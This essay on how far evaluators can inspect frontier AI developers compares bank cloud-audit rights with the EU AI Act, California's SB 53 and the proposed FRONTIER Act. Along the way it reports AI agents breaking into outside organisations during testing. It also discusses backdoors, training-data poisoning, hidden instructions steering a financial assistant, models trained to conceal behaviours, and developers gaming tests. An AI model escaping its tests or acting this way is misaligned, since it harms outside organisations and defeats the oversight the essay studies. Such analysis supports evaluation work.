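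If those sources were right, Amazon treated a statutory examination somewhat as if it depended on Amazon's consent. Its questions were reasonable, because detailed plans of its backup systems would be valuable to an attacker. But a bank would struggle to bargain with its own examiners this way, and the act is supposed to treat outsourced work as if the bank had done it itself. The act's wording may help explain why Amazon could bargain. It expressly extends regulators' enforcement powers over banks to service companies in which banks invest. For an ordinary contractor such as Amazon, it makes the work subject to "regulation and examination" but doesn't mention those powers. Regulators may have other ways to compel a contractor, but the paragraph covering contractors contains no penalty that the Fed could have cited.

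### What the EU can demand from a developer

The EU's AI Act does attach penalties to access. Four of its articles let the European Commission, mostly through its AI Office, check the developers of general-purpose models:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that a developer has to keep under the act, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
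- Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with the act or reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to the model is one of the grounds.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that from then on "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". The Commission doesn't have to work through a developer's customers, because the same law that grants access also lets it bar the developer from the European market.

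But the list of things to inspect is shorter than in the 2019 banking guidelines. Article 92 covers access to the model, but none of the four articles gives the AI Office a general right to enter a developer's offices or to interview engineers of its own choosing. The AI Office could demand logs as information under Article 91, but the developer's staff would search them, as OpenAI's staff did for METR. Draft procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

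The AI Office also has few staff for its work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to the title of Pisonero Hernández's article. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The power to appoint outside experts is therefore likely to matter as much to the Office as it did to bank supervisors who had no cloud engineers.

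The Commission first sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August that the questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. Two incidents then received closer attention. OpenAI's agents had intruded into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

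By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission was still using its Article 91 power to request information and had not begun to test a model.

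The act also may not cover what happened, because it exempts research activities and both incidents took place during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned this in October.

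The exemption makes some sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less for one that leads to a break-in at another company. Under a broad reading, the Commission could inspect OpenAI's products but not the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A clause copied from a bank's contract would leave the same gap.

### California's law and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents but gives outsiders no right to come in and investigate them. The state depends on developers' reports to learn that something went wrong, so it can miss events that fall outside the law's definition of an incident. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out the Hugging Face intrusion, which took place during an evaluation.

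The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would use a wider definition. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) treats any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorised access to its weights, as a "critical safety incident", whether or not anybody gets hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had occurred. The bill excludes behaviour during evaluations only where a model deceives its own developer in a test designed to provoke that. It doesn't define "loss of control", but the term would very likely cover 700 agents breaking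 into another company's systems.

It would also create a right of access, which SB 53 doesn't do. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sorts developers by size.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
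| Who inspects | An independent auditor, every year | The auditor, and also a verifier licensed by the government |
| What they check | Whether the developer follows its own published safety framework | Also whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| How often they report | Yearly | The verifier reports at least every six months |

Auditors and verifiers would get timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A verifier's work would include models the developer uses only internally. A developer that refused access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The government could order an extra assessment after an incident. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's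 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

On paper, the bill is closer to the banking guidelines than the AI Act is, because its access right includes staff and records and isn't limited to released products. The wording has two weak points. The inspectors may see what is "reasonably necessary", whereas a bank's inspector has "unrestricted" rights, so a developer could dispute each request. A developer may also forbid auditors to take notes, copy documents or remove anything, and may require them to work on its premises. The conditions that Amazon reportedly imposed on the Richmond examiners in 2019 would therefore be lawful in an audit under the bill. The verifiers would be better off, because restrictions on them would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and their reports would have to describe any material limit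 on what they saw.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace those laws when the federal version might not survive review. The commentary also criticises the bill for not protecting whistleblowers, although it sets up a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. That omission affects inspectors too, because inspectors with a few days and millions of records depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who risk dismissal have a reason to keep quiet.

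Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Some of the plan's requirements resemble what developers already offer voluntarily, but developers could no longer withdraw what the law required.

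David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a company is asking for rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Anthropic can afford to host evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. Size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would answer part of this objection by exempting start-ups, but the largest companies could still shape the requirements. The accusation is also about Amodei's motives, and doesn't settle whether inspectors would learn more with a legal right of access than with a company's consent.

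### Access by consent

For now, a private evaluator in the United States needs a developer's invitation. The biggest advantage of this arrangement is speed. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms sixteen days after what OpenAI called the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, while the Commission, despite its powers, was still reading OpenAI's written answers in December. Consent can also provide access before any law requires it. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the Commission's powers took effect.

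A developer that grants access by consent can also withdraw it. If OpenAI had refused the third visit, on which METR discovered the falsified records, METR could have objected only by publishing what it had and noting what was missing. Publication puts some pressure on a company that has already announced an investigation, but very little on one that never let anyone in, because no evaluator would know what there was to complain about.

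| Source of access | Who grants it | What can follow if the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The owner, in return for a customer's business | The customer can enforce the contract or leave, and a supervisor can forbid it to stay |
| Statute | A legislature | An authority can impose whatever penalties the law provides, such as fines or a ban |
| Consent | The owner, for as long as it likes | The evaluator can say publicly that it was refused |

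In practice, these sources of access overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office their first documents voluntarily, but they knew it could demand them. The examiners who visited Amazon had statutory authority but still accepted conditions that Amazon set. An evaluator without statutory authority has to rely on the developer caring about its reputation, which is more likely just after a scandal than in a quiet year.

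### Banks as customers of AI developers

Supervisors could put pressure on AI developers through their bank customers, as they did on cloud providers. European banks buy AI models, and a model delivered over the internet is a technology service under DORA, so the rules on contracts apply to its developer as they do to Amazon. How much access the contract must grant depends on what the bank does with the model. If the model drafts internal emails, the bank probably doesn't need full audit rights. If it supports a critical or important function, such as screening payments for fraud, the contract must include full audit rights, and these should extend to the developer even if the bank gets the model through a cloud company.

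A European bank that relies on a frontier model for important work should already have the right to inspect the developer. DNB's discovery in 2020 is a reason to check the contracts before assuming it does.

An inspector who used that right could learn some things that matter for AI safety. The bank needs to know whether a customer could trick the model into revealing somebody else's account details, how the developer tests a new version before switching the bank over to it, and who could steal or alter the weights. A model that sometimes deceives its users or hides its actions from monitoring is also a risk to the bank, so an inspector could fairly ask for the developer's test results. But the right covers only the service the bank buys, so the inspector could not examine unreleased models or tests of whether a model would help someone make chemical weapons.

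Supervisors might try to use their power over outsourcing to get outside evaluators access to AI models. DNB, for example, might bar Dutch banks from using a model unless its developer admitted independent safety evaluators. The argument that worked on Microsoft would be hard to reuse here. DNB may restrict outsourcing because outsourcing must not hinder its supervision of banks, so it would struggle to justify banning a model that serves banks well but is dangerous for other reasons. It would probably need a new law, and a legislature willing to pass one could regulate developers directly.

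The second premise is uncertain too. Developers want banks as customers, but deep access to a frontier model is riskier for them than a data-centre visit was for Microsoft, and a developer might decide that the banks' business was not worth the risk. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they compete hard. If one of them accepted evaluators and told every bank about it, as Microsoft did with its audit right, the others would have to explain why they had not done the same.

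Governments can also use contracts to secure access, and more simply, because they are customers themselves. A ministry can refuse to buy from a developer that turns evaluators away, and it can act on risks such as chemical weapons without having to link them to a payments system. According to the sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would preserve US states' procurement rules, so California could make outside evaluation a condition of its own contracts even if it lost SB 53.

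Either kind of customer would do better to ask for access early. DNB set its condition in 2011, when banks could still easily refuse the cloud and its threat to keep them out was believable. A bank that has already rebuilt its fraud checks around one company's model can't easily stop using it, and the developer, knowing this, will have less reason to agree when the bank's supervisor asks for a visit.

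## How much access to weights, logs and training data an evaluation needs

European banking rules make the depth and frequency of audits depend on risk and purpose, so a right to inspect a company doesn't by itself settle how deep the inspection should go. In *Audit frequency limitations* (2025), ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, states that a contract may cap the number of audits, for example at one a year, if the financial firm agrees to the cap rather than having the provider impose it. The firm must also still be able to carry out an extra audit when it doubts that the provider is performing the contract properly.

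Some financial lawyers think that a bank can oversee a supplier's AI without seeing the algorithms. Suppose a supplier uses a model to sort a bank's customer complaints. In Pinsent Masons' *Financial services firms need to secure oversight of suppliers’ AI use*, Angus McFadyen suggests that the bank ask for records of how the supplier validates and monitors the model, and for a right to inspect how staff supervise and update it, rather than for the code or the full datasets. He sees little use in a detailed technical review, because the models keep changing. Solicitors Journal makes the same argument but recommends more scrutiny as the supplier relies more on AI. If a model both does the work and checks it, the bank can't treat the check as independent.

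The lawyers' approach is sensible when AI is one of the supplier's tools and the bank mainly wants its complaints sorted. If the model sorts them badly, customers will soon tell the bank. Nobody gets such feedback on whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, so an evaluator can't rely on outcomes in the same way. The approach also conflicts with one of the lawyers' own demands. Solicitors Journal says audit rights should include confirming that the bank's customer data hasn't gone into anybody's model, and it is hard to see how an auditor could confirm that without some way to search the training data.

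A developer can give an evaluator access in three main ways. It can let the evaluator query its servers through an interface, which may offer much more access than customers get. It can let the evaluator work on site under supervision. Or it can hand over a copy, which the evaluator keeps under agreed security. The appropriate method differs for weights, logs and training data.

### Weights

Besides showing what a model can do without its safeguards, access to the weights, even indirect access, reduces the number of queries that ordinary tests need. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. With text alone, the evaluator has to ask the question many times and count the correct answers. But the model computes a probability for each possible next word, and an evaluator who can read those probabilities gets a good estimate from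 a single query.

Some faults, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase. An evaluator typing ordinary requests will probably never enter it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect backdoors to stay very hard to detect through queries, even for an evaluator with the full dataset.

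An evaluator also needs to know that the model being tested is the one being sold. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need a sensor, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and it controls the servers. A simple partial remedy would be to give each version an identifying number that reveals nothing about how the model works. Proving that the number is correct would be harder and might require cryptography.

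A leak of the weights would be the worst, but smaller leaks matter too. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs can reveal parts of its internal design.

Almost none of this work requires a copy of the weights, because the evaluator's software can run on the developer's servers. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives the basic reason to prefer this arrangement, which is that the owner can enforce rules on use and withdraw access later. An owner who hands over a copy cannot recall it. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A copy might still be justified for a government laboratory whose test questions are secret, since sending them to the developer's servers would expose them.

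### Logs

An evaluator can use a model's weights to study how it tends to behave, but needs logs to establish what it did in a particular incident and who was affected. Logs also show how often a problem occurs in real use and whether anyone responded to alerts. Without them, an evaluator can still test the current model, but the developer may have updated it since the incident without telling anyone.

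In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list the evidence an investigator should collect, including requests and answers, the standing instructions in force at the time, the documents the system fetched and the calls it made to other software. The activity inside the network and the full text assembled for the model to read before it answers are some of the best evidence, but they last only moments and are rarely recorded. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. In practice, a developer has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

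Charnock and colleagues sort the information an evaluator might receive into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. Both they and Hurel and colleagues, in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, leave out records of how customers used the model.

Customers' conversations with a model can include medical details and business secrets, so the best way to examine them is through supervised searches on the developer's machines, with names removed. The evaluator also needs assurance that nobody has edited the files. One method is to compute a short code from each file and give the evaluator the codes on the first day. If anyone later changes a file, its code will no longer match. This would protect the evidence without handing over any conversations, although it can't reveal anything deleted earlier. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with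 Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the work of OpenMined, which builds tools for research on private data. Future versions of the tools could stop an owner from deleting logs or swapping the model during an audit, but in 2025 this was still a plan.

Even a complete log might show that a model recommended a bad investment without showing whether its training or a planted document was the cause.

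### Training data

Without the training data, an evaluator can't tell whether a model worked something out or had seen it before. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. This impressed researchers, but it looks less impressive once you know that people post TikZ drawings of animals online and that the model may have trained on many of them. Training data can also reveal how much dangerous material got past the developer's filters, and where a strange behaviour came from.

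Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure about training data. At the minimal level, a developer describes which topics and sources it left out and which dangerous topics it included. At the substantial level, it adds the share of the data that contains dangerous material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator also learns how the developer gathered and cleaned the data and can run controlled searches on it. In January 2026, they found no frontier developer that appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level.

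Developers have several reasons for this secrecy. The data may contain personal information, and human feedback is expensive to collect. Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy can protect a developer from copyright claims or hide its mishandling of data. An evaluator should respect the first two reasons, but the last is a good argument for giving outsiders access to the data.

The right form of access to training data depends on what the evaluator is checking. A yes-or-no lookup is enough to check whether the data included a particular test question. An evaluator looking for harmful material without knowing what form it takes needs to read samples and follow leads. A search tool on the developer's machines would meet most of these needs if the evaluator chose the samples. A full copy would be enormous and would carry all of the data's privacy problems.

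### Whether deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A year later, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective deliberately trained into a model. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team with only interface access did not. The result supports deeper access, but it comes from only a handful of teams. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered, because the successful team had both.

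Goyal and colleagues (November 2026) tried to measure the value of access by running artificial audits in which they knew the right answers. A small neural network, called a probe, plays the auditor. It receives whatever information the auditor would have, S, and produces an estimate, h(S), of the property under investigation. They then vary three resources:

- **Access (ℓ)** starts with the model's answer alone, then adds the scores or probabilities behind the answer, then the activity of its hidden layers, beginning near the output.
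- **Data (n)** is the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute (p)** is the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

For every combination, they record the best score that any probe achieved, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with equal scores form a curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from high access with little data to low access with a lot of data, an auditor can trade access for data. If the score stays flat as access increases, the extra access did not help with that task.

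The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The gap is |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction and A marks the group. The experiment involved training 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor could already see.

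In the second task, the developer cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different case from the one it was asked about. A lender might do the same by rejecting an applicant and then showing the auditor its decision on a similar applicant it had accepted. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small classifiers, probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute they had. Adding access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the result by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. With full access, the average probe therefore reached roughly 0.7 and still made many mistakes.

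The third task was to detect lies by four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer under those instructions but a right answer to the same statement without them.

| What the probe had | Average score for lie detection |
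|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to the first hidden layer raised probe scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But probes that used only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

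The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. Results on that kind of lie were slightly worse with access to hidden layers than with probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned signs of the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. This is the most worrying result in the paper because evaluators mostly care about lies that nobody asked for.

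The study is also limited because two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. A better method might get more out of the same resources, so the scores are minimums. The researchers tested access only to the activity inside a network. They didn't test what an auditor gains from retraining a model, searching its training data or reading its logs, so the study can't settle how much of that access to grant.

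Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that tools that look inside a model can do worse than good questioning. They trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which got the model to continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the three best questioning tools, and one meant to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

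These results depend on the investigator, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes barely used a tool, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A skilled human team might learn more from the model's internals. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, and the ranking of tools changed with the method used to train those behaviours into the model.

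Even so, the study weakens the idea that an evaluator should always ask for the deepest access available. It also shows that "black-box" access can include much more than an ordinary chat window allows. The best tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message or finish a reply that the investigator had begun. A developer could therefore improve evaluations a good deal by allowing these uses through its interface, without giving anyone access to the model's internals.

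### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels that give developers and evaluators a shared vocabulary. Each level combines access to the model, time and information about the model.

| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, a description of safeguards | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
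| AL2 | Also retraining on the evaluator's examples, and word probabilities | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity, and retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

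The levels are meant to specify the access that the EU's code of practice promises evaluators. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. But they reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators of two Claude models had been given about a week, and that no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a closed model.

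AL1 already goes well beyond what customers get, and AL3 doesn't include a copy of the weights. But people may use these labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels but describe AL3 as full access to the weights and the training data. A developer that agreed to "AL3" could end up in a dispute over whether it had promised a summary of its training data or the data itself.

Charnock and colleagues also say that the different parts of access don't appear to be substitutes for one another, while Goyal and colleagues found that they can be. The disagreement is only partial. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, and in Goyal and colleagues' test with the cheating developer, no number of queries made up for seeing only the final prediction. Whether one kind of access can replace another depends on the fault the evaluator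 is looking for. This is a good reason to choose the question before the level of access, as a bank auditor would.

### What could go wrong, and for whom

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** somebody gets a working copy, by stealing the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** somebody learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model.
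- **Model manipulation:** somebody alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** somebody gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** somebody steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's account still works after the evaluation ends, and somebody exploits it.

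Their matrix rates each kind of access an evaluator might have for these risks and for the real-world harm that could follow. There are six kinds of access in the summary, though the matrix has eight rows. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Reading the model's internals rates high for theft, and training data rates high for capability reconstruction. Plain queries are among the safest kinds overall, but still rate high for jailbreaks.

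Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model the riskiest kind of access. But retraining is one of the most useful things an evaluator can do, and Charnock and colleagues put it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on what happens to the altered model. If the evaluator retrains a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes it, no customer will use it, so the danger of manipulation mostly disappears. Somebody could still misuse the copy before the developer deletes it.

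The ratings are expert judgements that draw on published research, reported incidents and contributions from 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The matrix covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not regulators or law enforcement, so a legislator can't use it to judge whether a public inspectorate, with its own secrecy rules and secure buildings, would be a greater or smaller risk.

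Most of the proposed safeguards are familiar from ordinary computer security, and banks and cloud companies already use many of them. Developers would give evaluators logins that expire automatically, require a physical key as well as a password, and let them work in an environment from which they can't export files. Both sides would screen staff, train them in security and destroy the data afterwards.

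The list also includes recording everything an evaluator does, which creates a problem for the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues argue that both sides have secrets to protect. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private.

An evaluator mainly needs to keep its test questions secret, because if they leak into a model's training, later scores are worthless. A bank examiner can announce a test of a backup generator without spoiling it, because the generator still has to start. An AI developer may not want to see the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch the testing. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one,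 because the questions had to pass through OpenAI's systems.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three remedies. A trusted intermediary could watch the evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control. Developers might one day use cryptography to prove that they aren't recording an evaluator's queries, although Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on this in 2025. Sealed hardware could run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets. A demonstration had worked, but only for a standard benchmark, and it revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

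Evaluators' secrecy may limit what they find. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can offer that help without seeing the test, by giving evaluators more access and information. That seems right for test questions, but the case for keeping general methods secret is weaker, since outsiders also need to judge whether the evaluator did a good job.

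### One fault at four depths of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial advice firm that runs an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted examples in the training data, corrupted a document that the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in text that it reads. A model update may have gone wrong. The payment tool may also have had weak checks.

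An evaluator with only an interface can ask the assistant for investment advice several hundred times and count how often it recommends the product. If it often does, the fault is real, but the evaluator can't rule out any of the causes. If it never does, the evaluator learns very little, because the firm may have since removed the document or the developer may have changed the model.

Logs narrow down the cause a lot. Suppose they show that the assistant consulted the same document before each bad recommendation. The evaluator can replay those conversations with and without the document, many times because the answers vary. If the bad recommendations stop without the document, it very probably caused them. The logs should also show whether the payment tool requested authorisation. If the bad recommendations continue with clean documents and instructions, the fault is more likely to be in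 the model, but the evaluator can't yet say what it is.

With the weights, or an interface that can run any version of the model, the evaluator can test the versions from before and after the last update on the same conversations. If only the newer one recommends the product, the update introduced the fault. The evaluator can then compare the two sets of weights and look for a trigger. This would show where the fault is in the model and when it appeared, but not how it got there.

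If a model starts favouring a product after an update, the training data could explain why. An evaluator might search the examples added for the update and find two hundred invented conversations that praise the product. To confirm the cause, the developer would retrain the earlier version without them, and the evaluator would check whether the model still favours the product. Records of where the conversations came from might then identify the supplier, but they may not show whether anyone there acted on purpose.

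| Access | What the evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|
| Interface only | The assistant does, or currently doesn't, favour the product |
| Logs and replay | A document, hidden instructions or weak payment checks caused the harm, or the model itself is suspect |
| Weights | The fault is in the model and arrived with a particular version |
| Training data | Particular examples caused it, and a particular source supplied them |

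No single company holds all of this evidence. The advice firm has the documents and its assistant's logs, while the developer has the weights and the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that developers have no standard way to disclose such evidence to an outside investigator. An evaluator with complete access to what the developer holds could spend months searching the training data for a fault that was in one document on the advice firm's server.

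## Pooled audits

A large cloud provider may have thousands of financial customers with the same right to inspect it. It can't host a separate inspection by each one, but if they all waited for one another, nobody would inspect it. In a pooled audit, several customers audit the provider together or appoint someone to do it for them.

Pooled audits and certifications both produce one report for many readers. In a certification, the provider usually hires the auditor and decides which services to cover, whereas the members of a pool set the questions themselves. A pool has less power than a supervisor, who may be able to order the provider to fix a fault. Its members have only their contracts, so they can press for a fix or take their business elsewhere.

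### How regulators came to accept pooling

In May 2017 the EBA published draft recommendations on cloud outsourcing that listed pooled audits among the ways a bank could use its audit right. The law firm RPC read the draft very generously, telling banks in *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits* (2017) that they no longer had to secure an independent right to audit their cloud providers.

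Cloud companies supported pooled audits but wanted to help design them. In *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, their trade association, CISPE, proposed to the EBA that the customers and the provider set the scope and method together, that an outside auditor do the work, and that the customers pay, to keep the audit independent. But customer payment doesn't make an audit very independent if the provider has helped decide what the auditor examines. CISPE also wanted banks to turn to certificates before considering any audit of their own.

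NVB, the Dutch banks' association, was less hopeful. It said in its response that individual institutions lacked the bargaining power to get any access. It preferred to rely on certificates and outside audit reports, and called pooled audits "less realistic". Another respondent told the EBA that providers should organise pooled audits because banks typically found them hard to arrange.

The final recommendations came out on 20 December 2017 and applied from July 2018. They differed little from the draft, according to HSF Kramer's *Outsourcing to the cloud* (2018), and did not include CISPE's scheme.

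The EBA's 2019 guidelines, which replaced these recommendations, kept pooled audits as an option. Pinsent Masons' *EBA provides criteria for 'pooled audits' in CEBS update* read an earlier draft as letting banks pool only if, among other things, they checked that the audit covered their key systems and kept the right to run their own. In the final text, those conditions apply only to certificates and to reports that the provider supplies. Exempting pooled audits from them makes sense if members really control the audit, but less sense for a member that leaves the planning to others.

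### The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, began the best-documented pool in June 2017, while the EBA was still consulting. It wanted to move regulated work to the cloud and had to show that it could use its audit rights there. *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, by two Deutsche Börse managers (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018), describes how the group works.

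The group tried the idea out on Amazon in the second half of 2017. "Crew members" did the fieldwork, while "passengers" only helped to develop the concept and the broad scope. For the next audit, of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the group took no passengers. Every institution that wanted to join had to nominate at least one auditor and one legal contact. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Each institution gets an unrestricted audit right from the provider in its own contract.
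2. It signs the group's collaboration agreement, which is open to any regulated financial institution with such a right.
3. The group's coordinator sends the provider a list of members, and the provider confirms that each of them has the right.
4. The provider waives its confidentiality terms for the members taking part.
5. Those members sign a second agreement, for this audit only, on scope and staffing.
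6. They rank the most severe risks, write a detailed plan and send the provider a letter with the scope, the dates, the participants and a first request for documents.
7. The auditors do the fieldwork, partly from their own offices and partly in the provider's data and operations centres.
8. They write up what they observed, the provider checks the facts, and the group sends it the final report.
9. Each institution decides what the observations mean for its own business. It can then pursue repairs with the provider alone or through the group.

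A pool can't work without the waiver in step 4. A bank that learns how a provider protects its servers normally has to keep that confidential, even from another bank that rents space on the same servers. With waivers, all participating members can see all the plans, evidence and reports. The provider can block the pooled audit by refusing the waiver, but it would then face a separate audit from each bank, which it presumably wants even less.

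Step 9 matters legally because a bank can't hand its responsibility to a group any more than to a provider. Banks can use the same evidence without having to agree on a response. If the auditors observe that Azure takes six hours to cut off a departing employee's access, a bank that keeps only training videos there may accept the delay, while one that runs payments there may demand a change before it moves anything else.

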